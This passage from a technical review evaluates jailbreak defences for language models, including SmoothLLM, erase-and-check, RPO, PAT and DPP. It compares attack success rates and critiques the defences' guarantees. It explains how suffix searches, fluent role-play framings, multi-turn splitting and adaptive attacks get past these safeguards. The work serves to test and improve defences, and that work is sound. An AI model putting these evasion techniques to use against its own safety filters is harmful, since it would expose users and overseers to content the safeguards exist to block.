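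Suffixes vary a great deal in how many requests they work for. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG with its default settings to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. They optimised each suffix for a single harmful request, then tried each on 741 requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

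The model's internals partly explain this difference. The chat format puts a few fixed tokens between the user's prompt and the model's answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked information from flowing from the suffix to these tokens, previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed. They also found that in some layers, nearly all the information reaching the last of these tokens came from the suffix rather than the request. The suffix's share was largest for suffixes that worked on the most requests. Rewarding a larger share during the GCG search made suffixes work on up to five times as many requests, without extra computation. Suppressing this share inside the model at least halved the attack's success rate.

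A defence's score therefore depends on which suffixes are in the test sample. If one suffix in a hundred is exceptionally strong, a test with 50 suffixes has a 60% chance of including none. An attacker can generate many suffixes, keep the best and reuse it. A better search can also change the whole distribution, as the fivefold improvement shows, and a sample from the older search would not reveal this. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not measure whether the strongest suffixes also survive character changes better, so their results don't directly predict how well SmoothLLM would work against those suffixes.

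### Fluent prompts and the vote

Attacks written in ordinary language are a more obvious problem for SmoothLLM. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target. Chao and colleagues ran it with 30 parallel attempts of up to three rounds each. It succeeded on 69% of requests to Vicuna using an average of 34 queries, compared with GCG's 256,000.

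Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 5% of characters changed, reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. A story with one character in twenty replaced is still readable, so the model can still understand it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found that, as they changed more characters, PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. *CCJA* (2025), which introduces another attack that produces coherent text, also reports that SmoothLLM stops GCG but is less effective against fluent jailbreaks.

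Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check on prompts optimised against the undefended models. The table gives the attack success rates on Vicuna in per cent. PRS, which also did well against perplexity filters, combines a written template with random search.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 4 | 17 |
| PAIR | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| Popular handwritten template | 90 | 73 | 1 |
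| PRS | 89 | 68 | 24 |

The 68% for PRS is hard to reconcile with Robey and colleagues' claim that SmoothLLM reduces the same random-search attack's success rate to near zero. Chao and colleagues found that PRS still succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4. The two teams used different requests and judges, which may explain part of the gap. Robey and colleagues also tried many combinations of copies and character changes and picked the one that gave the best result for their headline charts, whereas an operator has to choose the settings before seeing the attacks.

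SmoothLLM also makes answers worse, because the user receives a reply to a garbled prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. The loss can be much larger on tasks with exact instructions. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* that SmoothLLM reduced Vicuna's accuracy at following such instructions from 38.1% to 19.8%, though they were promoting a rival defence.

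Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this loss by answering the original prompt unless all or nearly all of the copies are jailbroken. They report that GCG's success rate on Vicuna stays at 0%. But a fragile suffix fails on most of the altered copies, so the rule as they describe it would answer the original prompt with the suffix intact, and either the description or the result must be wrong.

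The SmoothLLM paper also argues that the defender needs less computation than the attacker, since a GCG suffix takes about 90 minutes to find and SmoothLLM answers in about four seconds. The comparison is a little misleading, because the attacker searches once for a suffix that may work on many requests, whereas the defender runs the model ten times for every message from every user.

### Attacks on the defended system

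GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide because it changes prompts at random and takes a vote. Robey and colleagues state as a formal result that GCG cannot adaptively attack SmoothLLM. They still tried an indirect attack, building a substitute defence that changes tokens instead of characters and has usable gradients. They optimised suffixes against about ten altered copies at once, then tried them on the real SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones.

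This was a reasonable attempt, and few papers on defences from that period include one. But the formal result rules out only one algorithm. It does not cover other adaptive attacks, such as a search that uses only inputs and outputs and so needs no gradients. The failed transfer is also weak evidence, because a suffix that withstands token changes may not withstand character changes, which can alter how the text splits into tokens.

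Lin and colleagues ran PAIR, which needs no gradients, directly against the defended models. The table compares the success rates of these attacks, in per cent, with those of PAIR prompts made for the undefended model.

| Model | SmoothLLM, transferred | SmoothLLM, direct | Erase-and-check, transferred | Erase-and-check, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 52 | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
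| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 40 | 8 | 10 |

The increases are modest, but PAIR is a limited attack. Although it gets feedback from the defended system, its standard design does not search for prompts that still work after parts are altered or deleted. The direct figures are therefore still lower bounds on how often an attack could succeed, and for SmoothLLM on Vicuna that bound is already 60%.

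Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, did not adapt their attacks to the defences. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly role-play and invented scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six recent open models. Even with no defence, four of the models refused every prompt. Averaged over all six, the success rate was 13.33% with no defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check.

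Pratap and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM can make models less safe, citing Microsoft's Phi-4, on which successful attacks rose from 24 to 38 out of 100. Voting across altered copies can have this effect when an attack still works after the prompt is edited. But a difference that large would arise by chance in about one in thirty comparisons, and the study makes thirty, so this one could be due to chance.

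Their figures for erase-and-check also show a sign of noise. That defence either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it cannot make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. Yet with it in place, successful attacks on one DeepSeek model rose from 0 to 11. Random variation in the answers or errors by the judge could explain the increase. The averages support the conclusion that neither defence helped much against these prompts, but not any finer comparison.

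### Deleting the suffix

Erase-and-check tests shortened copies of a prompt with a safety filter, a separate model that labels text harmful or safe, instead of running the chatbot on them. The filter first checks the whole prompt. Erase-and-check then deletes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter after each deletion, until it has removed $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels even one version harmful, rather than taking a majority vote.

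The guarantee follows directly from this procedure. Suppose an attacker adds a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $r$. At some point erase-and-check will have deleted exactly as many tokens as $s$ contains, and the text that remains is $r$ alone. If the filter flags $r$, then erase-and-check must reject $r+s$, whatever the suffix says and however the attacker found it. Averaging over a set of requests gives

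$$\text{detection rate on } r+s \;\ge\; \text{filter's detection rate on } r, \qquad |s|\le d.$$

The certified rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain requests, and Kumar and colleagues could calculate it without running any attacks. A filter made by prompting Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained on AdvBench requests, caught all 120 they had kept for testing. Actual detection can be higher than the certified rate, since the filter may also flag a version that still contains part of the suffix.

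This is a much stronger guarantee than SmoothLLM's because it does not depend on suffixes being fragile. The deletions also contribute to the defence. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter alone, its detection rate fell from 100% to zero with suffixes of at most 20 tokens.

The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy, though. When Chao and colleagues tested erase-and-check with Llama Guard as the filter, the defence let through 17% of GCG attacks on Vicuna, more than SmoothLLM did, even though its guarantee covers suffix attacks like these. In a separate comparison on labelled conversations, Llama Guard had missed 61% of the harmful ones. The requests in their test also include more borderline cases than AdvBench. A certified rate of 92% or 100% on blunt AdvBench requests is weak evidence of the rate on requests that are harder to recognise.

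False alarms become more likely as $d$ grows, because the filter has to check more versions of each prompt. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts independently, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues' two filters did much better, passing 97% and 98% of safe prompts with up to 20 deletions, because successive versions are nearly identical. DistilBERT had the advantage of training on shortened safe prompts, and ChatGPT had written the safe prompts used in the test.

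Others have found a greater loss of usefulness. Lin and colleagues report that erase-and-check lowered Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions from 38.1% to 19.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also describes it as far more conservative than its own method. Chao and colleagues, however, saw no substantial rise in refusals on their 100 harmless requests, although they present that test only as a quick check for overly cautious defences.

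For suffixes, the number of filter runs grows only in proportion to $d$. If an attacker can insert a block anywhere in the prompt, erase-and-check must also try every starting point. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the text, it must try every combination of deletions. With the fast DistilBERT filter, allowing for six scattered tokens increased the time per prompt from 0.01 to 28 seconds.

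Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detects more than 90% of GCG attacks. However, they optimised those attacks against the filter alone, without the random deletion. As with SmoothLLM, the randomness also helps an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same prompt.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than $d$ tokens. Kumar and colleagues tested suffix limits of up to 30 tokens, while the attacks on adversarially trained models in the Purple Problem used 300. A defender can raise the limit, but this requires more computation and causes more false alarms, and an attacker can usually lengthen a suffix more easily.

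Rewording is a more serious gap. The guarantee holds only if the prompt contains the plain harmful request word for word, so that deletion can uncover it. If the attacker rewrites the request as a scene in a story, no deletion recovers the original. The filter may still recognise the story as harmful, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will. The guarantee also doesn't cover a request hidden in an image, which a text filter can't read, or one spread over several messages. Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four turns and got an average success rate of 42% with a conversation monitor in place. They succeeded on all six models, including the four that had refused every single-message attack.

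Their results for single messages match this account surprisingly closely. Erase-and-check had the same 13.16% success rate whether it could delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In all 1,800 records, the filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict. One would expect a few verdicts to change when half the text is gone, but they should stay the same if there is no separate suffix to remove.

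Erase-and-check probably did so well against PAIR, which also writes fluent text, partly because PAIR prompts often keep the request in plain view. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a story about a security team surrounds an explicit request for a program to take over devices. A filter that checks many shortened versions of the prompt has many chances to detect such a sentence. This is useful in practice, but it depends on the attacker's style, which an attacker who knows about the filter can change.

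### Certified methods since 2025

Later certified methods mostly refine the approach of altering a prompt and combining the results. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the share of text that it deletes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of the prompt but keeps the system's own instructions and chat format, since the application cannot work without them. Both adapt a technique from image classification, where adding random noise to a picture makes it possible to prove that no sufficiently small change can alter the result. For text, the proof covers a limited number of edits. This guarantee suits a short suffix better than a rewritten request, which may differ from the original in every word and still ask for the same thing.

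Lin and colleagues call their own method a guaranteed defence. It damages each copy of the prompt as SmoothLLM does, then repairs it by paraphrasing, summarising or correcting the text before the model answers. The repair preserves much more of the model's usefulness, with Vicuna's instruction-following accuracy at 36.7%, close to the undefended 38.1%. The guarantee is that the vote succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ provided that

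$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\varepsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is again the probability that a single copy leads to a refusal. With ten copies and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the condition is that the model already refuses about 89% of copies. This is a correct statement about voting, but it does not show that any attack meets the condition.

To connect the condition to the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ rises by at least $L$ for each unit of damage. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum rate, which they do not prove. That minimum could be zero for an attack that survives both damage and repair. PAIR succeeded on 22% of requests to Vicuna and 16% of requests to GPT-3.5 when they ran it directly against the best version of their defence.

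## Protective text added to the prompt: RPO, PAT and DPP

SmoothLLM runs the model ten times for every message. Placing a short fixed text next to the message adds very little computation by comparison, and developers have long written such texts by hand. Kim and colleagues tried two handwritten texts in the Purple Problem, and both failed against a new GCG search. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) and Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP), all from 2024, instead use a search algorithm to find the text.

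### How RPO finds its suffix

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, turned GCG around. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model agree to a harmful request. RPO looks for a suffix $d$ that makes the model refuse, even when a jailbreak comes before it. It uses two losses. $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model is likely to begin by refusing. For harmful requests $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the objective is

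$$\min_{d}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}(x_j^{*},d),\qquad x_j^{*}=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{A}(x_j)}\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(x,d).$$

The objective is nested because the defender's problem contains the attacker's. For any suffix $d$, the attacker picks the version of the request that is most likely to make the model comply. The defender wants the $d$ that makes the model refuse even that version. Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same structure, but it adjusts the whole model rather than 20 tokens.

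In the formula, $\mathcal{A}(x_j)$ contains every modified prompt that fits in the model's input. No algorithm can search that set, so RPO replaces it with three attacks: GCG, PAIR and a popular handwritten role-play template. Zhou and colleagues trained the suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 instructions from AdvBench. Every 50 steps, RPO generates new GCG and PAIR prompts with the current suffix in place, then keeps whichever jailbreak gives the lowest attack loss. Between selections, it improves the suffix with GCG's method, testing 64 candidates per step. Training ends after 500 steps, or about ten selections. The developer places the suffix after the user's message, where the user cannot edit it.

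### RPO's own tests

Zhou and colleagues began with the attack prompts JailbreakBench supplies for its 100 requests. The table gives the success rates in per cent, first without a defence and then with RPO.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58 → 0 | 82 → 16 | 79 → 70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 11 → 0 | 68 → 4 | 58 → 45 |
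| Llama-2-13B | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 → 0 | 76 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4 | 1 → 0 | 50 → 6 | 0 → 0 |

With RPO, GCG failed on all six models, though on three of them it had succeeded at most twice in 100 requests without any defence. A perplexity filter also reduced GCG's success rate to 0% or 1% on every model. Zhou and colleagues describe Llama-2-7B with RPO as the first model to be fully robust on JailbreakBench. Across the three attacks on that model, six of 300 attempts succeeded without RPO and none succeeded with it.

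The results for PAIR are much more impressive, especially on Qwen and GPT-4, because perplexity filters hardly affect its fluent prompts. The handwritten template still worked on 70% of requests to Vicuna, although RPO had trained on it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna has too little safety training for the suffix to build on. The training procedure may also be partly responsible. RPO trained on Llama-2, and Chao and colleagues found that the template fails on every request to that model even without a defence, so RPO may rarely have selected it as the strongest attack. They found the same for the GPT models, so the template's 0% success rates there don't measure RPO's effect.

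HarmBench was a harder test, with new kinds of request and four attacks that RPO had not trained on. With RPO, the average success rate over six attacks fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna, from 9.7% to 3.2% on Llama-2-7B, from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Nearly two thirds of the improvement on GPT-4 came from GCG, and the average over the other five attacks fell by only about 1.5 percentage points.

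Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on HarmBench to unfamiliar attacks and requests. Unfamiliar attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because the gain was also small against PAIR, which was used in training. On GPT-4, RPO reduced PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. An operator who relied on the JailbreakBench figure would have greatly overestimated the suffix's protection against HarmBench requests.

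Both tests used prompts from the benchmarks, which were not designed to defeat RPO. For an adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR on JailbreakBench requests with the RPO suffix in place. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 1% of the time and PAIR 20%, and on Llama-2-7B both scored 0%. They conclude that RPO remains the strongest defence under adaptive attack. However, the comparison is uneven because they used generic attacks on SmoothLLM and paraphrasing, which they considered too awkward to attack adaptively.

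These adaptive figures also look too low compared with the HarmBench results. The averages imply that ordinary GCG prompts, made without regard to RPO, succeeded on about 18% of HarmBench requests to Vicuna. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use such prompts, so this knowledge cannot explain a fall to 1%. The difference must come from the two lists of requests or from the way the search ran.

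### Tests by other researchers

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including RPO. Against RPO on HarmBench, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning reached a success rate of 98%, and a gradient attack based on GCG reached 96%.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar result in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, where they compared their own method with RPO, using the suffix from RPO's public code. With that suffix in place, GCG succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhou and colleagues had reported 0% for the same attack on the same model.

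| | Zhou and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | HarmBench |
| Protected model | Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | Not named |
| Gradient attack | GCG, 500 steps of 512 candidates | GCG, 500 steps of 512 candidates | GCG, following the original implementation |
| Main fluent attack | PAIR, 30 attempts of up to 3 rounds | AutoDAN, 100 steps | Reinforcement learning, 32 sessions of 5 rounds |
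| Judge | Llama Guard | List of refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier, with manual checks |
| Gradient result | 1% and 0% | 92% | 96% |
| Fluent result | 20% and 0% | 17% | 98% |

A stronger attacker plausibly explains much of the gap for fluent prompts. PAIR could send up to 90 prompts per request, while the reinforcement-learning attacker had 160 and could learn from one session to the next. It was also given the method section of the RPO paper. After each attempt it received a score that combined the likelihood of the target answer with the HarmBench classifier's result. Such a score is much more informative than a refusal. The example Nasr and colleagues print presents the request as background for a spy thriller and contains nothing aimed at RPO's suffix. They found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the protective text.

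The gradient results are harder to reconcile because all three teams used essentially the same algorithm. The Llama-2 results most likely differ because Zhou and colleagues' version of the attack was too weak to test a defence properly. With no defence in place, it succeeded on 2% of requests, compared with 55% for Xiong and colleagues' version.

Part of that difference comes from the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues' example prompts begin by telling the model to be harmless and helpful, whereas Xiong and colleagues removed the system prompt. In their comparison, GCG's success rate on undefended Llama-2 was 36% with a system prompt and 55% without one.

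The 92% may be too high. The judge was a list of refusal phrases, which can count useless responses as successes, and Zhou and colleagues mention that the model sometimes starts discussing RPO's gibberish suffix. GCG also did better against the defended model than against the undefended one, which is odd. Nasr and colleagues' 96% is less likely to be inflated, since they checked successful attacks by hand.

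None of this explains the 1% on Vicuna, where GCG had worked on 58% of requests without RPO, according to the same judge. The suffix may obstruct a 500-step search on that model, or the search may have needed a different starting point or more attempts. Xiong and colleagues' results on Starling-7B, another model with weak safety training, make strong protection doubtful. When they used a suffix that Zhou and colleagues had trained for that model, ordinary GCG prompts still succeeded 78% of the time.

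Nasr and colleagues do not name the model they attacked or give the attacks' success rate on it without RPO, so their test cannot show how much harder RPO made the attacker's job. If the model was weakly trained, GCG might have achieved close to 96% without RPO. Their figures still refute the claim that RPO resists adaptive attacks in general, because RPO is meant to work on any model, including this one.

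### RPO's theorem

Zhou and colleagues also present a theoretical analysis, which they say guarantees better robustness even on unseen instructions and attacks. It measures safety by a reward between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest response. They call the attacker used in training $\tau$ and a new attacker $\zeta$. The main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Diff}(P,\gamma(\tau),\zeta)\;\ge\;\mathrm{Diff}(X,\gamma(\tau),\tau)-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}+n\,p_{\zeta,\tau}.$$

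Here $\gamma(\tau)$ is the defence trained against $\tau$, $X$ is the set of $n$ training requests, and $P$ is the population they come from. "Diff" is the improvement in safety due to RPO, and $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the old one on a given request.

The text below the theorem says that protection may weaken as $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ grows, but that term has a plus sign in the formula, so the guaranteed improvement grows with it. The plus sign also appears in the proof and follows from how the paper defines the improvement, so it does not seem to be a misprint.

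Let $r_\tau(x)$ and $r_\zeta(x)$ be the lowest rewards that the two attackers can force from the undefended model on request $x$, and let $s_\tau(x)$ and $s_\zeta(x)$ be the same quantities with RPO switched on. The improvement against the new attacker should be the average of $s_\zeta-r_\zeta$. The paper instead uses $s_\tau-r_\zeta$, which compares the defended model under the old attack with the undefended model under the new one. That quantity splits into two parts:

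$$s_\tau-r_\zeta=(s_\tau-r_\tau)+(r_\tau-r_\zeta).$$

The second part is positive whenever the new attacker is stronger against the undefended model. A stronger attacker therefore increases the measured improvement by making the undefended model look worse, even though the defended model is never tested against it.

The proof then replaces the average of $r_\tau-r_\zeta$ with the share of requests on which the new attacker is stronger. This step fails if the new attacker is only slightly stronger on some requests, or much weaker on others. The factor $n$ is also wrong, because the expected share is just $p_{\zeta,\tau}$. With RPO's 25 training requests and $p_{\zeta,\tau}=0.5$, the theorem would guarantee an average improvement of more than 12 on a scale that ends at 1.

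The square-root term is a standard allowance for the error in estimating a population from a sample. For 25 requests and 95% confidence, it is about 0.24, or 24 percentage points. Even this allowance assumes that the defence was fixed before sampling, but RPO tuned its suffix on those same requests.

A correct bound is easy to derive. Let $q$ be the share of requests on which the new attacker forces a lower reward from the *defended* model than the old attacker does. On those requests the reward can fall by at most 1, and on the rest it does not fall. If the attack success rate is one minus the average reward, then with RPO switched on

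$$\mathrm{ASR}_\zeta\;\le\;\mathrm{ASR}_\tau+q.$$

This has the direction that the paper's text describes. But finding $q$ requires running the new attack against the defended model, so the bound cannot replace an adaptive test. The analysis does support the modest claim that, against known attacks on known requests, the best possible suffix is no worse than one that has no effect. It does not show that 500 steps of search find it.

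### PAT trains on harmless questions too

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, use a similar contest between attack and defence, but they add a reward for staying useful. PAT puts a 15-token prefix $d$ before the user's message and trains it against a 20-token attack suffix $a$. At each of 100 steps, it updates the attack suffix to make agreement more likely, then updates the prefix to reduce

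$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{help}}(d)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}(a,d).$$

$\mathcal{L}^{\text{help}}$ is low when the model still gives the expected answers to harmless questions, which Mo and colleagues took from real Bing searches. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more protection but makes the model less useful. PAT updates its attacker continually, while RPO does so only every 50 steps. However, PAT trains against only one kind of attack, a GCG-style suffix shared by 25 requests.

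PAT reduced the average success rate of five attacks made for the undefended model from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Attacks that took account of the prefix succeeded more often (see the table below). GCG adapted in this way succeeded 23% of the time on Vicuna and 12% on Llama-2, compared with 92% and 36% without PAT.

Mo and colleagues list GCG settings with only 100 steps, a fifth of the default. If the adaptive attack used the same settings, its success rates of 23% and 12% are probably well below what a full search would reach. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the strategy could make the defence less effective.

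They reply that such an attacker is unrealistic because developers can keep the prefix and the model's weights secret, so they see robustness to white-box attacks as an ideal rather than a practical goal. That is a fair argument against judging PAT by GCG, which needs gradients. It is much weaker against judging it by PAIR, which uses only the model's replies, because any user of a deployed chatbot can get those without seeing the prefix. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 1% with old prompts to 21% in the adaptive test.

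### DPP searches for readable text

DPP produces an ordinary sentence that a developer can read and check, whereas RPO and PAT produce gibberish. Xiong and colleagues start from a handwritten sentence and have GPT-4 rewrite it many times. A genetic algorithm then keeps the highest-scoring versions, swaps words for synonyms, exchanges parts between sentences and uses GPT-4 to revise them further. The score is a weighted sum of the log-probability of a refusal after a harmful prompt and the log-probability of the normal answer after a harmless one. They give helpfulness ten times the weight of refusal for Llama-2, and reverse the weights for Mistral-7B, which has less safety training.

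In the adaptive tests, the finished sentence came after the attacker's text, and each attack searched with it in place. The table compares PAT and DPP. All figures are success rates in per cent, and "earlier prompts" are attacks made without the protective text.

| Defence and model | Attack | No defence | Earlier prompts | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 |
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 |
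| PAT, Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | GCG | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| DPP, Llama-2-7B | GCG | 55 | 4 | 12 |
| DPP, Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN | 64 | 10 | 11 |
| DPP, Mistral-7B | GCG | 99 | 2 | 39 |
| DPP, Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 97 | 3 | 47 |
| DPP, Mistral-7B | PAIR | 100 | 4 | 84 |

Xiong and colleagues did not run PAIR adaptively on Llama-2, because it had worked poorly there without a defence. On Mistral, PAIR gained more from adapting than GCG or AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreaks instead of gibberish. Leaving out this test may therefore make DPP's results on Llama-2 look better than they are.

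This table is a poor basis for ranking the two defences, because baselines differ so much between papers that a gap of a few points means little. Zhou and colleagues report that PAIR jailbroke undefended Llama-2-7B on 4% of requests, while Xiong and colleagues report 10% and Mo and colleagues report 60%.

Some of the adaptive searches were also too weak. When Xiong and colleagues attacked RPO with AutoDAN, the earlier prompts succeeded 28% of the time and the adaptive ones only 17%. An attacker could reuse the earlier prompts, so the worst-case success rate is at least 28%.

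The position of the text seems to matter a great deal. Xiong and colleagues trained three DPP prefixes and three DPP suffixes for Llama-2. Adaptive GCG succeeded on average 57% of the time against the prefixes and 15% against the suffixes, compared with 55% with no defence, so the prefixes gave no protection against it. The reason may be that attack suffixes act mainly through the few chat-format tokens that follow them, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found, and a defensive suffix separates the attack from those tokens.

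That could also explain why DPP's best suffix for Llama-2 doesn't mention safety. It politely asks for "a thorough response" to the user's question. Xiong and colleagues interpret it as a gentle reminder, but an irrelevant sentence of the same length might work nearly as well against old GCG suffixes just by moving them away from the end of the prompt. A test with such a sentence would settle this and be easy to run.

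The suffix for Mistral includes an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if the question concerns "defective components", which creates a problem for the scoring. Xiong and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases (the paper prints this rule in reverse, which must be a mistake). The list for AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, a variant of PAIR, includes "I'm sorry", so a response that apologised and then gave the harmful answer would count as a refusal. It also includes "never" and "is not", which many long harmful answers would contain by chance. The reported success rates of these attacks against DPP may therefore be too low.

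A milder form of this problem affects PAT. Its training rewards responses that begin with a refusal, and Mo and colleagues judged whether GCG and AutoDAN attacks had succeeded by looking for refusal phrases. They used a stricter test for PAIR and TAP, in which GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. This avoids counting nonsense but misses harmful answers that are slightly incomplete.

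### What protective text costs

All three teams present their method as a low-overhead addition to an existing model, which needs no retraining. PAT and RPO add 15 or 20 tokens to a prompt. Zhou and colleagues estimate that finding an RPO suffix takes a few hours and about an eighth of the work of finding a GCG suffix. Developers can also attach a suffix or prefix found on an open model to prompts for a closed one, as the RPO and PAT teams did with GPT-4. Training DPP is more expensive because it relies on GPT-4 for the rewriting.

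The reported losses on harmless prompts are mostly small. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, RPO lowered Vicuna's score from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. PAT slightly raised the scores of Vicuna and Llama-2 but lowered GPT-4's from 9.32 to 8.77. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, PAT reduced GPT-3.5's score from 64.6 to 60.8. Changes elsewhere were smaller for both methods.

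DPP's effect on answer quality depends on the model. Xiong and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. With DPP, that rate rose from 81.4% to 83.0% on Llama-2 and fell from 90.3% to 75.1% on Mistral. The rise on Llama-2 may be partly due to longer answers, since the suffix asks for thorough answers and the same paper found that longer answers win more often. DPP suffixes developed from two other starting sentences lowered the rate to 74.6% and 70.7%.

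Neither MT-Bench nor MMLU is designed to measure over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues say they saw no unnecessary refusals, although short questions sometimes led the model to comment on the suffix. *SoK* (2026) tested RPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and found a much larger loss of usefulness. On one measure, RPO scored 64.6%, compared with 87.3% for SmoothLLM and 90.1% for Self-Reminder, which adds a handwritten sentence telling the model to be responsible.

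Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages, since strong attacks tend to be long and the suffix can cause odd replies to short questions. However, an attacker who knows the rule could avoid the defence by keeping the message short.

It is also unclear how much the search improves on a handwritten sentence. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, six kinds of unadapted attack succeeded 6.3% of the time on average against Self-Reminder and 16.8% against RPO. For four kinds of adaptive attack, the averages were 24.1% and 52.6%. RPO did preserve answer quality better. Mo and colleagues found almost no difference on Llama-2, where the average success rate was 1.4% with a handwritten reminder and 0.8% with PAT. They report a large advantage for PAT on Vicuna, but their figures for the reminder are identical to those with no defence on all five attacks, which looks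 like an error.

Adaptive tests weaken the claims that protective text makes a model robust more than they weaken the case for using it as one layer among several. A few extra tokens can stop many copied jailbreaks, and Zhou and colleagues write that RPO does not usually give full robustness and propose combining it with other defences. The value of the layer depends on how many copied attacks it stops that the other layers would have missed, and on how many harmless requests it spoils. An operator can measure both on its own traffic before deciding whether an optimised string is better than a plain sentence.

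## Twelve published defences tested again by stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including RPO, in a 2025 study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Only RPO and a method called Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks. The other ten defend against prompt injection, and none of the twelve handles images. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how researchers test defences than about jailbreak defences as a group.

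Other researchers had found similar results on a smaller scale. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues beat each of eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time.

### Four ways to run one attack

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising and updates whatever produces the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human contestants.

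The researchers used the gradient attack, GCG, only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

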